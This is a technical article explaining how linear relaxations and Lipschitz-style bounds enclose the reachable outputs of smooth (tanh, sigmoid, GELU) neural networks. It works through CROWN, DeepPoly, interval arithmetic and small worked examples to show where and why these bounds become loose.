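# Linear relaxation and Lipschitz bounds in neural network reachability, and where they become loose on smooth networks

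## The reachability problem for smooth networks

A feedforward neural network maps an input vector to an output vector by alternating two operations. The first multiplies by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, and the second applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to each coordinate separately. Reachability analysis concerns the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs.

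The reachability problem arises wherever a network's input is uncertain. For example, a network that steers a drone reads its position from sensors with some error, and an engineer needs to know that no reading within that error leads to a collision. Sampling can find a bad output but cannot rule one out, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Reachability tools therefore compute an enclosure, a larger and simpler set that provably contains every reachable output. Most of the research is about reducing the excess without requiring too much computation.

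Much of that research concerns the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces joined by a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. Smooth networks use activations with at least two derivatives everywhere, such as tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU and SiLU (also called Swish).

### From a set of outputs to one maximum

Tools rarely compute the shape of a reachable set directly. They look for one number at a time. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, fix a direction c in the output space and look for the largest value of c·f(x) over the input set X. Call that maximum s(c). Every reachable output y then satisfies c·y ≤ s(c), which geometrically is a flat wall that the reachable set touches and never crosses. Walls in several directions c₁, …, cₖ enclose the set in a polyhedron:

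{ y : cᵢ·y ≤ s(cᵢ) for i = 1, …, k }

With two outputs and the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the polyhedron is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use rotated rectangles to follow a simulated quadrotor through ten time steps, and the enclosure from each step is the input set for the next.

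Replacing s(c) with a larger number only moves the bounding hyperplane outwards, so upper bounds on the maxima still give a valid enclosure. Adding directions can shrink the polyhedron, but only as far as the convex hull of the reachable set. If the set is banana-shaped, for example, the polyhedron still includes the hollow side.

The core task is to find an upper bound on the maximum of a scalar function f over an input set X. The same methods bound the minimum from below, because the minimum of f equals minus the maximum of −f. Checking a classifier is a problem of the same form. Suppose output 3 is the score of the correct label and output 7 is the score of a wrong one. If the maximum of f₇ − f₃ over X is negative, no input in X gives the wrong label the higher score. X is usually either a ball, the set of inputs within Euclidean distance ε of a centre, or a box, the set of inputs whose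 coordinates each lie within ε of the centre's. In both cases, ε is called the radius.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a weight matrix, a bias vector and an activation, with rational numbers as the entries, and a network as a sequence of layers whose dimensions match. For m layers, with a₀ = x and a linear last layer,

zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ and aₖ = σ(zₖ) for k = 1, …, m − 1,

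f(x) = Wₘaₘ₋₁ + bₘ.

The coordinates of zₖ are the pre-activations, the inputs to the activation functions. As x ranges over X, each pre-activation ranges over an interval, called the neuron's pre-activation interval. Past the first layer, tools seldom compute this interval exactly and instead use a slightly larger one that contains it.

An upper bound is sound if no input in X produces a value above it. The gap is the difference between the bound and the true maximum, and a loose bound has a large gap. For procedures that return a yes or a no, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines an algorithm as sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it always terminates. A tool that computes a single sound bound and stops may leave the question undecided, because a bound above the safety limit could mean either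 that the network is unsafe or that the bound is loose.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

All the difficulty comes from the activation. Replacing it with the identity makes the network an affine map and turns its verification questions into linear programs, which *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classifies as solvable in polynomial time.

ReLU keeps much of that structure. Take a neuron whose pre-activation interval [l, u] contains zero in its interior. The relation a = max(0, z) holds exactly when some t equal to 0 or 1 satisfies

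a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ut, a ≤ z − l(1 − t).

Setting the binary variable t to 1 forces a = z, and setting it to 0 forces a = 0. Using one such variable per neuron makes the whole problem a mixed-integer linear program. A solver can find the exact maximum, but it may need exponential time. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that smooth networks have no general formulation of this kind. A curve like tanh has no finite set of straight pieces to switch between.

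*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) summarises complexity results for ReLU and smooth networks. For ReLU networks, deciding whether some input in one convex region is mapped into another convex region is NP-complete, even if no hidden layer has more than four neurons. (A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for them.) Keeping the layers narrow therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, which the construction creates through depth.

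Hardness results for exact questions about smooth networks are stronger but less complete. Bournez and colleagues report that exact verification is ∃ℝ-hard, that is, at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, for a range of activations. These include every nonlinear polynomial and activations from which one can build the exponential function on some interval, such as ELU, arctan and the Gaussian. The theorem does not cover tanh, sigmoid or GELU. It also assumes that some neurons may use the identity as their activation. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), one of the works behind these results, leaves open whether several of its theorems hold without this assumption.

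For tanh and sigmoid the doubt is more basic: does any algorithm always finish with the right answer? Isac and colleagues tie this to a problem that Tarski posed and that has stood open since the 1950s, whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. In one direction the link is easy. Sigmoid and tanh are fractions of exponentials, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify these networks. The reverse direction rests on the identity, valid for 0 < x < 1,

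σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x,

with σ the sigmoid. Once a network can express the logarithm it can express products, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and from there the rest of Tarski's language. The catch is the term ln(1 + x). To get it, the proof brings in a further activation, ln(max(0, z) + 1), which few networks use. The equivalence therefore holds for networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and this fourth function, and the proof does not carry over to tanh alone.

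Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, had already shown that sigmoid reachability is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. They also proved decidability without the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, under assumptions they call mild. One assumption is that e raised to each first-layer bias is rational. This is restrictive because e raised to any nonzero rational power is irrational, so a network whose first-layer biases are ordinary decimals meets the condition only if they are all zero.

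Allowing a small error changes the complexity of the problem. In the version that Bournez and colleagues study, the algorithm must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and it may give either answer in between. This problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish and softplus networks with at most six neurons per layer. Hardness carries over from ReLU networks because smooth neurons can approximate them closely. Any smooth activation with nonzero slope is almost straight over a tiny range, so tanh(hx)/h passes x along nearly unchanged. With h = 0.1, an input of 1 comes out as 0.997. Smooth neurons can also approximate the ReLU's kink, since softplus(kz)/k stays within (ln 2)/k of ReLU. The construction uses up to six neurons per layer, four to carry the values and two to build the kink.

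The same reduction shows that, for some fixed η > 0, computing the worst-case output of such a network to within η is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, every sound bound that runs in polynomial time has a gap above η on some network. Those networks are artificial, and Bournez and colleagues caution that a worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained ones. When a tolerance is allowed, the reachability problem is in the same complexity class for smooth and ReLU networks. But smooth networks have no general exact method, so in the literature on them "complete" tends to mean complete up to a tolerance that the user sets.

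### How much the activations bend

Because an exact answer is unavailable, the analysis depends on how well a simple function approximates the activation, which is controlled by the activation's derivatives. The first derivative limits how fast the activation can change. The second, its curvature, measures the departure from a straight line, and the third measures how quickly the curvature changes. The values below come from differentiating each activation function and finding the extremes of its derivatives.

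| Activation | Largest \|σ′\| | Largest \|σ″\| | Largest \|σ‴\| | Curvature peaks at | Curvature changes sign at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | 0.770 | 2 | ±0.658 | 0 |
| sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.125 | ±1.317 | 0 |
| softplus | 1 (approached, never attained) | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0 | nowhere |
| GELU | 1.129 | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0 | ±1.414 |
| SiLU | 1.100 | 0.5 | 0.308 | 0 | ±2.399 |

With t = tanh z, the first three derivatives of tanh are 1 − t², −2t(1 − t²) and (6t² − 2)(1 − t²). The second is largest in absolute value at t² = 1/3, where it reaches 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770, the constant that Sharifi and Fazlyab also use. The third is largest in absolute value at z = 0. Sigmoid is ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), so its entries are those of tanh divided by 4, 8 and 16. The derivative of softplus is sigmoid, so its row is the sigmoid row shifted one column to the right. The second derivative of GELU is φ(z)(2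 − z²), where φ is the standard normal density, and that of SiLU is s′(z)(2 − z tanh(z/2)), where s is the sigmoid. As a rough check on the first column, *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives a common bound of 2 on the first derivatives of sigmoid, SiLU and GELU.

An activation is either convex or concave between sign changes of its second derivative. There, a chord bounds the curve on one side and any tangent bounds it on the other, so enclosing the curve is easy. It is harder when the pre-activation interval contains a sign change.

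The slopes of GELU and SiLU dip below zero, to about −0.129 and −0.100 respectively, so neither function is monotone. Sharifi and Fazlyab assume slopes of at least zero, which, as stated, excludes both functions.

These numbers are global maxima, but only the part of the curve over a neuron's own pre-activation interval matters for that neuron. At z = 3, for example, the curvature of tanh is only about 0.02. The numbers are also derivatives with respect to the pre-activation, which depends on the input through weights. The second derivative of tanh(wx) with respect to x is w² times as large and the third is w³ times as large, so for w = 2 the entries 0.770 and 2 become 3.08 and 16.

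### An example small enough to solve

A network with one input and two tanh neurons can serve as a yardstick for every method:

h(x) = 2 tanh(1 + x) − tanh(1 + 2x), with |x| ≤ ε.

To find the true maximum of h, we set its derivative, h′(x) = 2 sech²(1 + x) − 2 sech²(1 + 2x), to zero. The derivative is zero only when 1 + x and 1 + 2x have the same absolute value, which happens at x = 0 and x = −2/3. For ε up to 0.5, only x = 0 is in range. The second derivative there is 4 tanh(1) sech²(1) ≈ 1.28, which is positive, so x = 0 is the minimum, with h(0) = tanh(1) ≈ 0.7616, and the maximum is at an endpoint. It is at the left endpoint both for ε = 0.1, where h(−0.1) ≈ 0.7686 and h(0.1) ≈ 0.7673, and for ε = 0.5, where h(−0.5) ≈ 0.9242 and h(0.5) ≈ 0.8463.

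The oldest and cheapest way to bound such a function is interval arithmetic, which replaces every quantity in the network by an interval that contains it. For a weighted sum, the top end of the result combines the top ends of the terms with positive weights and the bottom ends of the terms with negative weights. An increasing activation sends the ends of an interval to the ends of its image. (For GELU and SiLU the lowest point of the dip may fall inside the interval, and then it replaces the lower end.) Applied to h, the steps are these:

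| Step | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for 1 + x | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| Interval for 1 + 2x | [0.8, 1.2] | [0, 2] |
| Largest 2 tanh(1 + x) | 1.6010 | 1.8103 |
| Smallest tanh(1 + 2x) | 0.6640 | 0 |
| Upper bound on h | 0.9370 | 1.8103 |
| True maximum | 0.7686 | 0.9242 |
| Gap | 0.1684 | 0.8861 |

At ε = 0.5 the bound is nearly double the true value. At ε = 0.1 it is closer, but the enclosing interval is still almost fifty times as wide as the true range. For |x| ≤ 0.1, the function stays between 0.7616 and 0.7686, while interval arithmetic gives [0.599, 0.937].

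This excess comes entirely from adding the neurons' intervals, each of which is exact. The first term is largest at x = ε and the second at x = −ε. Interval arithmetic adds these two maxima, even though no single x produces both.

### Two meanings of "order"

For small ε, the interval bound is close to h(0) + 1.68ε, where 1.68 is 4 sech²(1), while the true maximum is close to h(0) + 0.64ε². The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to ε. Halving the radius ε from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the gap from 0.168 to 0.084. A method has convergence order p if its gap shrinks in proportion to εᵖ, so interval arithmetic has order one. With order two, halving the radius would cut the gap to about a quarter, and with order three to about an eighth. A higher order guarantees a smaller gap only when ε is small enough. For example, a gap of 10ε² is smaller than a gap of 2ε only when ε is below 0.2.

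The literature also uses "order" for the number of derivatives that a method evaluates. Entesari and Fazlyab index their bounds by the highest derivative that goes into the local model at the centre of the region:

- A zeroth-order bound takes the value there and a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change.
- A first-order bound takes the value and the gradient, with a cap on the second derivatives to cover the remainder.
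- A second-order bound adds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, with a cap on how fast that matrix changes.

The bound always involves a derivative one order higher than the method's name suggests, and the resulting polynomial in the radius is also one degree higher. The paper that sets out this naming scheme once calls its own second-order construction third-order. A claim that a tool "uses second-order information" can mean either that it computes a Hessian or that it only bounds one. The convergence order depends on how a method combines its pieces as well as on which derivatives it computes and bounds.

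That last point separates two families of methods. One encloses each neuron, then composes the enclosures layer by layer. It includes interval arithmetic and CROWN, a widely used method that bounds each activation with straight lines. The other family approximates the network as a single function of its input. In the example, the two terms of h have slopes of +0.84 and −0.84 at x = 0. A method that differentiates the whole network cancels these slopes and gets exactly zero, while interval arithmetic adds their magnitudes.

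Sharifi and Fazlyab argue that working end to end can in principle reduce the excess that builds up through composition. It does not eliminate the excess, because an end-to-end expansion still needs a bound on its remainder. Both their method and that of Entesari and Fazlyab compute this bound layer by layer from the weight matrices, using norms that discard some of the same cancellations.

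## Replacing each activation by two straight lines

Interval arithmetic overshoots on the example network h because it keeps only the range of each neuron's output and discards how that output depends on x. Linear relaxation keeps part of the dependence. On a neuron's pre-activation interval [l, u], it encloses the activation between two straight lines:

αᴸz + βᴸ ≤ σ(z) ≤ αᵁz + βᵁ for every z in [l, u].

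A weighted sum of lines is also a line, so if two neurons share an input and push the output in opposite directions, their slopes can cancel. Interval bounds cannot capture this cancellation.

Two methods established the technique within a few months of each other. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. The two work in mostly the same way and differ mainly in the lines they use for smooth activations. Both are still in use. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) counts DeepPoly among the most widely used certifiers of its kind. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) report in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General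 Activation Functions* that α-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN that also tunes its lines, is the basis of the tool that won the verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025.

### Which line goes where

Tanh, sigmoid and arctan are S-shaped, convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. If the pre-activation interval stays on one side of zero, one line is the chord between the curve's endpoints and the other is a tangent.

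An interval that contains zero is more awkward, because the chord may cross the curve. CROWN's upper line then starts at the left endpoint of the curve and touches the curve again at some point d ≥ 0. There is no closed formula for d, so a binary search solves

(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

If the solution is to the right of u, the chord lies above the whole curve and is used as the upper line. The mirror-image construction from the right endpoint gives the lower line.

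| Interval | CROWN, upper line | CROWN, lower line | DeepPoly, upper line | DeepPoly, lower line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave part (l > 0) | Tangent at any d in [l, u] | Chord | Tangent at u | Chord |
| Convex part (u < 0) | Chord | Tangent at any d in [l, u] | Chord | Tangent at l |
| Across the inflection point | From the left endpoint, touching at d ≥ 0 | From the right endpoint, touching at d ≤ 0 | Through the right endpoint, with the smaller end slope | Through the left endpoint, with the smaller end slope |

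DeepPoly finds its bounding lines without a search. Over any interval, an S-shaped curve has its smallest slope at one of the endpoints. If we draw a line with that slope through the right endpoint, it falls more slowly than the curve as we move left, so it stays above the curve.

CROWN leaves the choice of tangent open, and a common choice is the tangent at the midpoint of the interval. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, credit Henriksen and colleagues with a proof that this tangent encloses the least area. This holds because the area under a line over [l, u] equals the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint. Every tangent to a concave curve lies on or above the curve there, and the midpoint tangent touches it, so no other tangent has a smaller area under it.

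The table does not cover every smooth activation. DeepPoly's rule assumes an increasing activation whose only inflection point is at zero, so it excludes GELU and SiLU. CROWN can handle any activation if someone supplies two valid bounding lines. GELU has two inflection points, so choosing its lines requires handling more cases.

### Eliminating the layers one by one

Suppose that every neuron has its two lines and that the goal is an upper bound on f(x) = Σ cᵢσ(zᵢ) + b, where the zᵢ are the pre-activations of the last hidden layer. If cᵢ is positive, a larger σ(zᵢ) raises f, so the upper line has to replace the activation. If cᵢ is negative, a smaller σ(zᵢ) raises f, and the lower line replaces it:

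f(x) ≤ Σ₊ cᵢ(αᵢᵁzᵢ + βᵢᵁ) + Σ₋ cᵢ(αᵢᴸzᵢ + βᵢᴸ) + b,

where Σ₊ runs over the neurons with cᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ₋ over the rest. The right-hand side contains no activation from this layer. Each zᵢ is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, so multiplying out and collecting terms gives an expression of the original form, one layer shorter and with new coefficients. Repeating the step removes the layers one at a time until only the input is left. The literature calls this back-substitution.

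Back-substitution chooses a neuron's upper or lower line by the sign of the neuron's collected coefficient. An early neuron may affect the output along many paths, some raising it and others lowering it, and back-substitution adds these contributions before choosing a line. The same neuron can contribute its upper line to the bound on one output and its lower line to the bound on another.

At the input the bound reads f(x) ≤ λ·x + c. Over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, each coordinate goes to whichever end of its range the sign of λⱼ favours, and the maximum is

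λ·x₀ + ε Σ|λⱼ| + c.

Over a Euclidean ball, the length of λ takes the place of the sum of absolute values. Neither case calls for an optimisation solver.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a ReLU network small enough to follow by hand. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and the first layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], where the upper line for ReLU is the chord z/2 + 1. A neuron in the second layer adds the two outputs, so its pre-activation is at most

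(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two occurrences of x₂ cancel. Interval arithmetic lets each ReLU output reach 2 and arrives at 4, while the true maximum is 2.

Keeping more lines per neuron would describe each activation more closely, but it would multiply the number of possible substitutions. With two lower lines per neuron and p neurons with positive coefficients, there are 2ᵖ ways to substitute, and each gives a different lower bound. DeepPoly avoids this by keeping only one line above and one below, which leaves one way to substitute. Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, this procedure returns the same bound as a linear-programming solver working from the same lines, and is much faster. Any looseness therefore comes from the lines themselves and from the intervals on which the tool drew them.

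A line that bounds tanh on [0.5, 1.5] may cross the curve outside that interval, so a tool needs sound values of l and u for each pre-activation before it can draw the lines. For the first hidden layer, the pre-activations are linear in the input and the intervals are exact. For the second layer, the tool treats each pre-activation as the output of a shorter network and runs back-substitution twice, once for the upper bound and once for the lower. It can then draw that layer's lines and move on to the third. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) obtain their intermediate bounds in the same way in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*.

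This repetition takes most of the computation. Passing a whole layer of n neurons back through one earlier layer takes about n³ operations, and every layer requires its own passes through all the layers before it. The CROWN paper gives the total for m layers as O(m²n³) and reports about one minute on a single processor core for networks with over 10,000 neurons. DeepPoly has a variant that stops the substitution at an intermediate layer and inserts the stored intervals there, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

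### The gap of one neuron

How far can a line stray from the curve? Take an interval of width w = u − l on which σ is concave with curvature at most κ, so that −κ ≤ σ″ ≤ 0. Let e(z) be the height of the curve above its chord. Then e is zero at both ends, and e″ = σ″ because a chord has no curvature. Compare e with the parabola

q(z) = (κ/2)(z − l)(u − z),

which is also zero at both ends and has second derivative −κ. The difference q − e has second derivative −κ − σ″, which is never positive, so q − e is concave. A concave function that vanishes at both ends of an interval cannot be negative in between. Hence

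0 ≤ e(z) ≤ (κ/2)(z − l)(u − z) ≤ κw²/8.

The last step holds because the product is largest at the midpoint, where both factors equal w/2. For a convex curve, the same argument applies to its negative.

The same limit applies to the midpoint tangent, because its error at distance t from the midpoint is at most κt²/2, and t is at most w/2. The chord is exact at the ends of the interval and least accurate near the middle, while the midpoint tangent is exact in the middle and least accurate at one of the ends. If the tangent is taken at an endpoint, as in DeepPoly, the distance from the point of tangency can reach w, so the limit is κw²/2, four times as large.

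For tanh, the limits and the actual largest gaps compare as follows. Here κ is the largest curvature on the interval in question.

| Interval | Width w | κ | Limit κw²/8 | Largest gap, chord | Largest gap, midpoint tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.95, 1.05] | 0.1 | 0.670 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| [0.9, 1.1] | 0.2 | 0.698 | 0.0035 | 0.0032 | 0.0033 |
| [0.8, 1.2] | 0.4 | 0.742 | 0.0148 | 0.0128 | 0.0136 |
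| [0.5, 1.5] | 1 | 0.770 | 0.096 | 0.078 | 0.089 |
| [0, 2] | 2 | 0.770 | 0.385 | 0.283 | 0.342 |
| [2, 4] | 2 | 0.136 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

Doubling the interval's width roughly quadruples the gap. At width 0.1 the relaxation is almost exact. On [0, 2] the tangent is off by as much as 0.342, while tanh rises by only 0.964. The gap also depends on where the interval lies. On [2, 4], where tanh is nearly flat, the chord's gap is about a twentieth of its gap on [0, 2].

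The limit does not cover intervals that contain the inflection point. On [−3, 3], for example, tanh runs from −0.995 to 0.995. The binary search finds that the line from the left endpoint touches the curve at d ≈ 0.970, which gives the upper line 0.439z + 0.323. By symmetry, the lower line is 0.439z − 0.323. The two lines are 0.645 apart over the whole interval, and at z = 3 the upper one reaches 1.64, although tanh never exceeds 1. DeepPoly's relaxation is much looser here. Its lines have slope 0.0099, the slope of tanh at ±3, and are 1.93 apart, which is hardly better than the 1.99 gap between the bounds from interval arithmetic.

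This case is so bad because the interval is wide. Tanh has almost no curvature close to zero, and on a short interval [−a, a] CROWN's two lines are only about a³/6 apart. For a = 0.1 that is 0.00017, about a twentieth of the chord's gap on [0.9, 1.1], which is equally wide.

### What two neurons lose together

In the example network, h(x) = 2 tanh(1 + x) − tanh(1 + 2x), both pre-activation intervals lie in the concave part for ε up to 0.5. An upper bound on h takes the upper line of the first neuron, which has coefficient +2, and the lower line of the second, which has coefficient −1. With midpoint tangents, the first is the tangent at 1 and the second is a chord. Written in terms of x, they give:

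| Step | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper line for tanh(1 + x) | 0.7616 + 0.4200x | 0.7616 + 0.4200x |
| Lower line for tanh(1 + 2x) | 0.7488 + 0.8481x | 0.4820 + 0.9640x |
| Upper bound on h(x) | 0.7743 − 0.0081x | 1.0412 − 0.1241x |
| Its maximum, at x = −ε | 0.7752 | 1.1032 |
| True maximum | 0.7686 | 0.9242 |
| Gap | 0.0066 | 0.1790 |
| Gap of interval arithmetic | 0.1684 | 0.8861 |

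The gap is about 25 times smaller than interval arithmetic's at ε = 0.1, and five times smaller at ε = 0.5. Most of the improvement comes from the slopes, because 2 × 0.4200 nearly cancels 0.8481. DeepPoly's endpoint tangent gives 0.793 at ε = 0.1. Its gap is 0.025, close to four times as large, as expected from the formulas.

The remaining gap comes from a second cancellation, between the curvatures, that straight lines cannot represent. Near x = 0 the two terms of h are approximately

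2 tanh(1 + x) ≈ 1.523 + 0.84x − 0.64x²

−tanh(1 + 2x) ≈ −0.762 − 0.84x + 1.28x².

In the true sum, the first neuron's downward bend offsets half of the second neuron's upward bend and leaves 0.64x². The relaxation bounds each bend separately. The tangent replaces −0.64x² by its largest value, zero, reached at x = 0. The chord replaces 1.28x² by its largest value, 1.28ε², reached at x = ±ε. No single x produces both, so the upper bound is about h(0) + 1.28ε², which exceeds the true maximum of about h(0) + 0.64ε² by roughly 0.64ε². Interval arithmetic is loose for the same reason, but there the terms bounded separately are slopes rather than second derivatives.

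As an extreme case, suppose a network computes tanh(1 + x) in two separate neurons and subtracts one from the other, so its output is always zero. Back-substitution uses the upper line for one copy and the lower line for the other, which gives an upper bound of 0.089 for |x| ≤ 0.5. The bound is above zero because the relaxation allows one copy to lie on its upper line while the other lies on its lower line, even though both neurons have the same input.

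The opposite happens with tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1). The second neuron's pre-activation is near −1, where tanh is convex, and its coefficient is negative, so both terms are concave. The upper bound uses a tangent for each neuron, 0.7616 + 0.42x for the first and −0.7616 + 0.42x for the second. Their difference is the constant 1.5232, which is the function's maximum, attained at x = 0. The lower bound uses chords, whose difference is also constant and equals the function's minimum, attained at x = ±ε. The enclosure is therefore exact for every ε below 1. At ε = 0.5, the true range is [1.367, 1.523], while interval arithmetic gives [0.924, 1.810].

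So the gap depends both on the curvature of individual neurons and on whether their bends reinforce or oppose one another. A method that bounds every neuron separately does not account for cancellation between opposing bends.

Two outputs can also share a neuron, and then the loss is avoidable. In the small ReLU network of Singh and colleagues, one output is r + s + 1 and the other is s, where r and s are the outputs of the last two ReLU neurons. The first output has the interval [1, 5.5] and the second has [0, 2]. Subtracting the intervals gives [−1, 5.5] for the difference, which doesn't show whether the first output always exceeds the second. Applying back-substitution to the difference gives [1, 4], which proves that it does, because s cancels before any activation is relaxed. A tool that checks a classifier should therefore subtract the two rows of the last weight matrix first and then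 bound the resulting output. This cancellation works only for a neuron that both outputs use. If two different neurons share an input, only the slopes of their bounding lines can cancel.

### How the gap grows with depth

In a deeper network, the enclosure of one layer determines the intervals of the next. Suppose the output of h is the pre-activation of another tanh neuron. For ε = 0.5, its true interval is [0.762, 0.924], which is 0.163 wide. Linear relaxation gives [0.583, 1.103], which is 0.521 wide, or 3.2 times the true width. The gap of a chord grows with the square of the width, so the limit κw²/8 for the new neuron is 0.026, compared with 0.0025 for the true interval. The original gap of h also passes through the new neuron, scaled by the slope of its line, and adds to the error that the next layer receives.

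The same calculation works for a whole layer. Suppose all the neurons in a layer have intervals of width at most w within one part of the curve, and a neuron in the next layer has incoming weights whose absolute values add up to S. Its pre-activation bounds can each be off by Sκw²/8, so its interval can be too wide by Sκw²/4. With tanh and S = 10, intervals of width 0.2 add at most 0.08 to the next layer's intervals, and the errors stay manageable over several layers. Intervals of width 1 can add 1.9, and the next layer's neurons can already have intervals like [−3, 3], where the bounding lines are correspondingly loose.

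Experimental results are consistent with this. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) observes that DeepPoly's precision on a nonlinear operation depends on how tight the incoming intervals are. Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared tools for sigmoid-like networks and found that the certified radius, the largest perturbation for which a tool can prove that the classification does not change, tends to be larger when the intervals stay tighter from layer to layer.

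For a fixed network, depth does not change the convergence order. Every pre-activation interval shrinks in proportion to ε, every neuron's gap shrinks at least as fast as ε², and a fixed number of layers with fixed weights only multiplies these gaps by constants. Linear relaxation therefore has order at least two, compared with one for interval arithmetic, even though the tool never evaluates a second derivative. On h, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the gap by a factor of 27, close to the factor of 25 expected for order two. The constant on ε² can grow rapidly with depth and the size of the weights, and it may matter more than the order at the radii users care about.

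This looseness is difficult to measure on trained networks because nobody knows the true maximum. The CROWN paper reports certified radii for networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When every pixel may change independently, the average radius is 0.026 for ReLU, 0.021 for sigmoid and 0.012 for tanh. Looser lines for tanh may explain part of the difference, but the networks compute different functions, so the tanh network may also be less robust.

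An adversarial attack searches for a misclassified input near the original. The number of images for which it finds none is an upper limit on how many can be proved robust. Kern and colleagues ran an attack on 100 MNIST images and a convolutional GELU network, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255. It found no counterexample for 92 images, and α-CROWN, before any tuning of its lines, proved 64 of them robust. They allowed a change of only 1/255 on a larger GELU network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The attack found no counterexample for 60 of these images, and α-CROWN with untuned lines proved 11 of them robust. For the other 49, either the bound was too loose or the attack missed a counterexample.

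## Choosing better lines, and how far they can go

For each neuron, many tools pick the valid lines that enclose the least area. This makes that neuron's relaxation tight, but Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that it can conflict with getting a tight bound on the network's output, which is what the user needs.

### A tighter neuron can loosen the network

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons, whose pre-activations, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, both range over [−2, 2]. One neuron enters the final score with weight 7 and the other with weight −1, and the task is to prove that the score stays positive.

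On [−2, 2], the smallest-area lines have slope 0.204 and are 0.055 apart. The tangents at the two endpoints have slope 0.105 and are 0.342 apart, so they enclose about six times the area. Yet the endpoint tangents prove the property and the smallest-area lines do not:

| Lines | Enclosure of the score |
|---|---|
| Smallest area for both neurons | [−0.079, 6.073] |
| Endpoint tangents for both neurons | [0.177, 5.817] |
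| Best choice for each neuron | [0.307, 5.693] |
| True range | [0.334, 5.666] |

The score is lowest when the neuron with weight 7 has pre-activation −2, which forces the other neuron's pre-activation to be 0. At −2 the endpoint tangent is exact, while the smallest-area line lies 0.055 below the curve, which becomes an error of 0.38 after multiplying by the weight. For the other neuron, only the error at 0 matters, and it is 0.027 for the smallest-area line and 0.171 for the endpoint tangent. The best choice is therefore endpoint tangents for the neuron with weight 7 and smallest-area lines for the other. A rule that uses only a neuron's interval cannot produce this combination, because both neurons have the same interval.

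The conflict also shows up on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues computed average certified radii for 20 sigmoid networks with three published rules. VeriNet's rule, which minimises area, did best on 13 networks, and DeepCert's rule, which uses a tangent parallel to the opposite line, did best on the other seven. Their average radii never differed by more than about 3%. RobustVerifier's rule, a Taylor expansion at the midpoint, came last on all 20.

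Zhang and colleagues therefore define tightness by the result at the output. Let f_L and f_U be the linear bounds that back-substitution returns for one choice of lines. The choice is network-wise tightest if, for every output and every other choice with bounds g_L and g_U,

min f_L(x) ≥ min g_L(x) and max f_U(x) ≤ max g_U(x),

with x ranging over the input set X. Finding such lines means optimising over all the lines in the network at once. In a deep network this problem is not convex, because the lines of one layer determine the intervals on which the next layer's lines must hold.

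With a single hidden layer, the intervals are exact and do not depend on the choice of lines, so a gradient search can find the best lines. This search produced the third row of the table for the example above.

Zhang and colleagues also solve the problem for monotone networks, in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input enters the first layer with weights of a single sign. All the neurons then reach the upper ends of their intervals at the same corner of the input box, so an upper line that is exact at that end, such as DeepPoly's endpoint tangent, adds no error there. The gain is modest for a single output, because evaluating the network at that corner already gives the exact maximum. Comparing two classes is harder, because subtracting one row of output weights from another usually produces weights of mixed sign. The guarantee covers that comparison only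 if the tool bounds the two outputs separately.

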